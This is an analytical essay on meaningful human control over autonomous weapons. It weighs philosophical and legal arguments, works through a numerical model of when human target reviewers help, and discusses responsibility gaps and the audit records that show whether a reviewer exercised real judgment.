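All of these definitions except the Center for a New American Security's require that someone can intervene. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, considers that too strict because many armed forces already use defensive systems that may leave no time to intervene. In his own definition, control is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes. The interceptor would meet this definition if engineers had tested it well and a commander had limited its use. But existing practice is only evidence of what governments accept, so it doesn't show that an operator with two seconds to act has any control.

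### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on Fischer and Ravizza's philosophical theory of moral responsibility instead of a list of features. Under this theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an injured stranger in the street, know they should help, and still be unable to leave the house. They lack this kind of control because even a strong reason doesn't change what they do.

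Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for a machine and the people around it. One, the tracking condition, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Checking this means asking what would happen if the facts were different, such as whether the system would register children if they were at the target, and whether the attack would stop.

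A good record isn't enough to satisfy this condition. One image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies actually detected snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an interceptor that has never launched at a helicopter may recognise helicopters, or it may ignore anything that flies slowly. Testers could find out which by sending a slow hostile drone.

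The tracing condition requires at least one person who helped to design or use the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know that a classifier is poor but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that this is their job but overestimate the classifier because they lack training. No one then meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

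Pressing an approval button does not by itself satisfy either condition. The planners at Minab presumably had strong reasons to avoid a school, but their process did not respond to the fact that one was there. A weapon can also be under control in this sense without anyone approving each shot.

Control also doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of the attack, and is guilty for that reason.

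The theory doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond, or whose reasons count if, say, a commander wants speed and a legal adviser wants another check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say both depend on the context. Two people could therefore accept the whole theory and still disagree about a particular weapon.

### "A person must decide on each lethal act"

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

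Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from this experience that a person must make the lethal decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers tell the difference by inferring intent from the surroundings, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to misidentify.

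Others would require human control in every case. The philosopher Peter Asaro insists that a human must decide to start each attack, close to the time it happens. The Holy See has argued that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. On that view, using even a weapon that never made a mistake would wrong the people it killed.

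Heller (2023) replies that critics of autonomous weapons rely too much on the fact that the weapons aren't human. Human soldiers have biases, get frightened and angry, and trust bad information. In Ramos's own story, an experienced leader with good information still chose the wrong place. Ramos acknowledges that software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports. His story is better evidence that humans can take responsibility for a decision than that they will get it right.

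Sharkey (2018) agrees that autonomous weapons can violate human dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons do too, which weakens the argument from principle. An artillery crew, for example, may kill people it has never seen. Sharkey therefore advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Requiring a person to decide seems most convincing for attacks on people in crowded places, where context matters most, and least convincing for shooting down an incoming missile.

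### "Judgment belongs in design and mission limits"

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks last-minute human intervention is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Suppose soldiers hear that a white van may be carrying explosives. Most white vans are harmless, so they look for clues in how a van moves and where it stops. If those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a tired soldier with seconds to decide may do no better.

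Someone also has to decide how many bombs the system may miss to avoid one attack on an innocent driver. Santoro wants armed forces to decide this beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to whoever sees the van. Operators would still watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, such as a sudden change in the kinds of vehicles it selected, but they wouldn't second-guess each choice.

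He is right that soldiers shouldn't each invent their own standard for acceptable civilian deaths. But his case against overriding the system applies to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", and operators often have more. The base's operator may hear by radio that a medical helicopter has changed its route. Engineers could connect the radio to the software, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

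Early judgment also has to come from people who understand the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who thinks that NATO's existing targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control without an operator at the moment of attack. They object that these procedures may ask too much of a commander. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon:

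- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby;
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place;
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision;
- whether staff could deactivate it immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software;
- how well its operators are trained.

A procedure that requires a general to consider all of this can't ensure that the general is able to. If the general can't, moving judgment to an earlier stage may mean that nobody exercises it.

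### "Supervised autonomy is enough against fast attacks"

C-RAM is an American system that defends bases by shooting down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It can work with a person in, on or out of the loop. DiNapoli argues that people can control it even when it fires by itself, because engineers have analysed what counts as a threat and written that judgment into the program. He distinguishes three ways to exercise control: design and testing, direct operation, and supervision. When there is less of one, more of the others is needed.

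Some critics object that no human can keep up with the data these systems process. DiNapoli answers by comparing the supervisor to a conductor, who doesn't have to play every instrument. A person supervising a swarm of drones can't check each one, but she can correct the swarm if some of them act against her intentions.

This is a good argument for defence against objects that arrive within seconds, but this kind of supervision works best against repeated mistakes. Suppose a fault makes the base's system launch at a group of friendly aircraft, one every ten seconds, and the supervisor needs 25 seconds to notice and stop it. By then the system will have launched three interceptors, so the supervisor can save the fourth aircraft but perhaps not the first. A conductor also hears a wrong note at once, but the Patriot crews in 2003 had no immediate sign that their target was friendly.

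The Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects its target. One way to reduce the problem is to change the weapon's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely deal with cyclists. Similarly, the base could send all friendly aircraft around the area its interceptors defend. Supervised autonomy may then be enough, because there would be few innocent aircraft for the system to hit.

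### "A nominal reviewer is worse than none"

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early press reports blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already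 knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but that aircraft still had the old ones.

This could happen to someone who approves targets. The reviewer catches few errors, but the approval reassures everyone else and gives investigators someone to hold responsible. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) warns that approval can become a "nominal input" without legal or moral reflection. Senior officers may also find the approval reassuring. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, describes a temptation to use machine outputs as "moral insulation", so that leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. Without a nominal reviewer, it would be clearer that whoever chose to use the system is responsible.

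Elish doesn't recommend removing operators. She studied public blame in civilian accidents, not legal liability in war, and she found that the operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had traced them to the software. The reports on Minab have likewise concentrated on the database, the software and decisions made at senior levels, not on a single reviewer.

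Unfair blame is a reason to change who gets blamed, but it isn't enough reason to remove a reviewer who sometimes saves lives. The argument for removal therefore depends on how much good the reviewer does.

### Does any reviewer help?

Suppose a targeting system makes 100 recommendations, and 5 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. The table gives the average results of three policies under these hypothetical rates.

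| | Approve everything | Use the reviewer | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Sound strikes refused | 0 | 4.75 | 95 |

The reviewer prevents 1.5 wrong strikes (5 × 0.30) and adds 4.75 wrong refusals (95 × 0.05). If W is the harm from a wrong strike and R the harm from a wrong refusal, review is better than approving everything when

1.5W > 4.75R, so W > 3.2R

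Therefore, not every reviewer helps. This reviewer helps only if a wrong strike is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

There is also an upper limit. Refusing everything prevents the 3.5 wrong strikes that the reviewer misses but gives up the 90.25 sound ones that the reviewer allows. It is the better policy when

3.5W > 90.25R, so W > 25.8R

Someone who thinks a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal should want a much better reviewer than this one, or no strikes based on the system's recommendations.

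The same reviewer is harder to justify when the machine is more accurate. If only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, the reviewer prevents an average of 0.3 wrong strikes and adds 4.95 wrong refusals per 100 recommendations. The reviewer then improves the outcome only if a wrong strike is more than 16.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The reviewer might also become complacent and catch even fewer errors.

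When there is time, a commander can improve these figures by having a second officer check each rejected recommendation. Suppose that officer reinstates four out of five of the sound ones and none of the wrong ones. Wrong refusals fall from 4.75 to 0.95, and review is worthwhile even if a wrong strike is only about two-thirds as bad as a wrong refusal. There could be time for this second check when the target is a bridge, but not when it is a missile that arrives in 28 seconds.

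The calculation treats all wrong strikes as equally bad, so it may understate how much the reviewer helps. If one of the five wrong strikes would hit a crowded school and the other four would hit empty buildings, a reviewer who stops only the school strike catches 20 percent of the errors but prevents nearly all of the deaths.

It may also be too generous, because it assumes that the reviewer's presence doesn't change what anyone else does. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians can gradually weaken as states accept less human judgment and treat probabilities as legal assessments. Suppose analysts become less careful because they know that someone will review their work, and the error rate rises from 5 to 7 percent. The reviewer still catches 30 percent of the errors, but 4.9 wrong strikes per 100 proposed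 now get through, almost as many as without any review. The reviewer also refuses some sound strikes. In this case, review would bring very little benefit to weigh against Elish's concern about blame.

### Why people weigh the errors differently

Part of the disagreement arises because people have different situations in mind. In missile defence, wrongly refusing to fire can be worse than wrongly firing, so even a fairly good reviewer may do harm. In a planned strike on a warehouse, a wrong refusal usually means the target can be reviewed again the next day, while a wrong strike may kill a family.

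The two errors also harm different people. Wrongly refusing a strike may harm the commander's own soldiers, while wrongly approving one often harms civilians on the other side, who have no say in the decision. A humanitarian organisation and an army can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to use the system.

Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that states have no shared standard for how many errors an autonomous weapon may make. "Accuracy" can also mean different things. A classifier that finds 99 percent of enemy vehicles may still mistake many buses for enemy vehicles.

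People who object in principle to machines killing humans would reject the calculation itself, because they don't think a better ratio of correct to mistaken strikes can make up for the lack of a human decision. More data won't settle that disagreement, though it might settle many of the others.

### Who is responsible when many people and systems shape a decision?

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible for a harm. In criminal law, the difficulty is usually intent or knowledge. If nobody meant to attack civilians or knew that the weapon would, an unlawful result may not be a war crime.

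Heller argues that this gap isn't unique to machines, because soldiers also kill civilians by accident without committing a crime. The gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 10 out of 1,000 attacks, and someone is criminally responsible in 4 of those cases. The gap is the other 6 cases. If autonomous weapons wrongly killed civilians in 3 out of 1,000 attacks, the gap would be smaller even if no one was ever criminally responsible, and fewer civilians would die.

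Bo replies that the two can't be compared so neatly, because armed forces mostly combine people with machines, and an error may come from the data, the software, how the screen presents a result and the officer who reads it. She also doubts the claims of superior accuracy, and doesn't think the existing gap among human soldiers should be accepted. Also, if nobody ever has to answer for the 3 cases in the example, nobody has much personal incentive to reduce them to 2.

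To illustrate how to divide responsibility, DiNapoli describes a drone that a commander sends to attack a man in a blue hat. If the drone kills a civilian because several men in the area were wearing blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If it mistakes a yellow hat for a blue one, the responsibility may lie with the people who designed and tested it.

Responsibility for many real failures would be harder to divide. Suppose an engineer notes in a test report that the interceptor's classifier confuses helicopters with drones in heavy rain. The training course leaves this out because the base is in a desert. A year later, the army moves the system to the coast, where a new operator approves a launch at a helicopter during a storm. Santoro would judge everyone from the engineer to the commander by the distinctions military law already makes between honest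 mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. This is sensible, but an inquiry might find four small, understandable mistakes and no negligence.

It would be better to find the gap before the system is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that some people can prevent the harm and feel that doing so is their job, as well as to find who is to blame afterwards. They think operators have a duty to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. In the example, the army could have required one named officer to compare the test report with the conditions on the coast before the move.

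But the named officer who signs needs to understand the report and have the power to delay or refuse the move. Without both, the officer would be another moral crumple zone, just at a higher rank.

### Records that distinguish judgment from a rubber stamp

Investigators can't tell from the word "approved" whether anyone thought about the target. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgment may become a formality when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

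The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI already call for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. Those would help investigators to understand how engineers built a system, but not what a reviewer did on a particular night. For that, they would need records like these:

| Record | What investigators could find out |
|---|---|
| A copy of the reviewer's screen, with the date of each source | Whether the reviewer could have seen the error |
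| The reviewer's own assessment, entered before the recommendation appeared | Whether the recommendation changed their mind |
| Files opened, time spent and number of cases waiting | Whether the reviewer looked at the evidence, and had time to |
| A specific reason for the decision | Whether it rested on anything besides the software's verdict |
| The software version, its known faults and the confidence level for recommendations, with the name of whoever chose that level | Who else shaped the decision |
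| Refusals, and what happened to them | Whether the reviewer was really free to refuse |

No single record is enough to show that a reviewer exercised real control. A file may stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else, and busy people soon learn to paste the same reason into every form. A quick review can also be sound, because an experienced officer may need only 20 seconds to reject an obvious mistake.

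The reviewer in the earlier calculation rightly or wrongly rejects 6.25 percent of recommendations, which would be 12 or 13 out of 200. If the log contains 200 approvals and no rejections, the reviewer almost certainly isn't catching errors at the assumed rate, unless the software has become much more accurate. To rule out that explanation, investigators need cases in which they know the right answer. They could get these from planted errors or from later evidence about the targets.

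Good records can also protect the reviewer. If they show that the screen displayed a military compound and no sign of a school, the inquiry has to look at the people who maintained the database and designed the display. That protection is weak if the commander under investigation holds the only copy, so someone outside the chain of command should keep another.

The record of refused strikes may be the most useful one, and the easiest to forget, because a refused strike leaves no damage to investigate. If commanders overruled most of a reviewer's refusals, or moved the reviewer to another job after a few of them, the approvals that followed are poor evidence of what the reviewer believed.
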